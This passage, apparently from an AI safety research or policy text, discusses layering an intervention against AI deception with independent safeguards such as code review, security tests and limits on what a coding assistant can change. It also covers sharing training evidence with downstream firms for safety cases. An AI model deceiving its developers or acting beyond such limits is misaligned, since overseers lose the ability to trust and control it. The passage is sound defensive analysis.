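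The second outcome is a real possibility if both steps rely on the same definition of the mechanism. Developers would gain more by combining the intervention with protections that work differently, such as human review of the code, automated security tests and limits on which systems the assistant can change. These protections would also catch some honest mistakes, which an intervention against deception would not prevent.

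Companies that build products on a frontier model could use such evidence too. Barrett and colleagues studied a fictional robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write its code, and concluded that the firm would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model. Developers do not currently supply such safety cases. A developer that had steered its model could give customers the target, the changes to the data, the number of training runs and the results after each later stage of training. A customer like the robotics firm could then weigh this evidence in its own safety case, alongside the robot's other safeguards.
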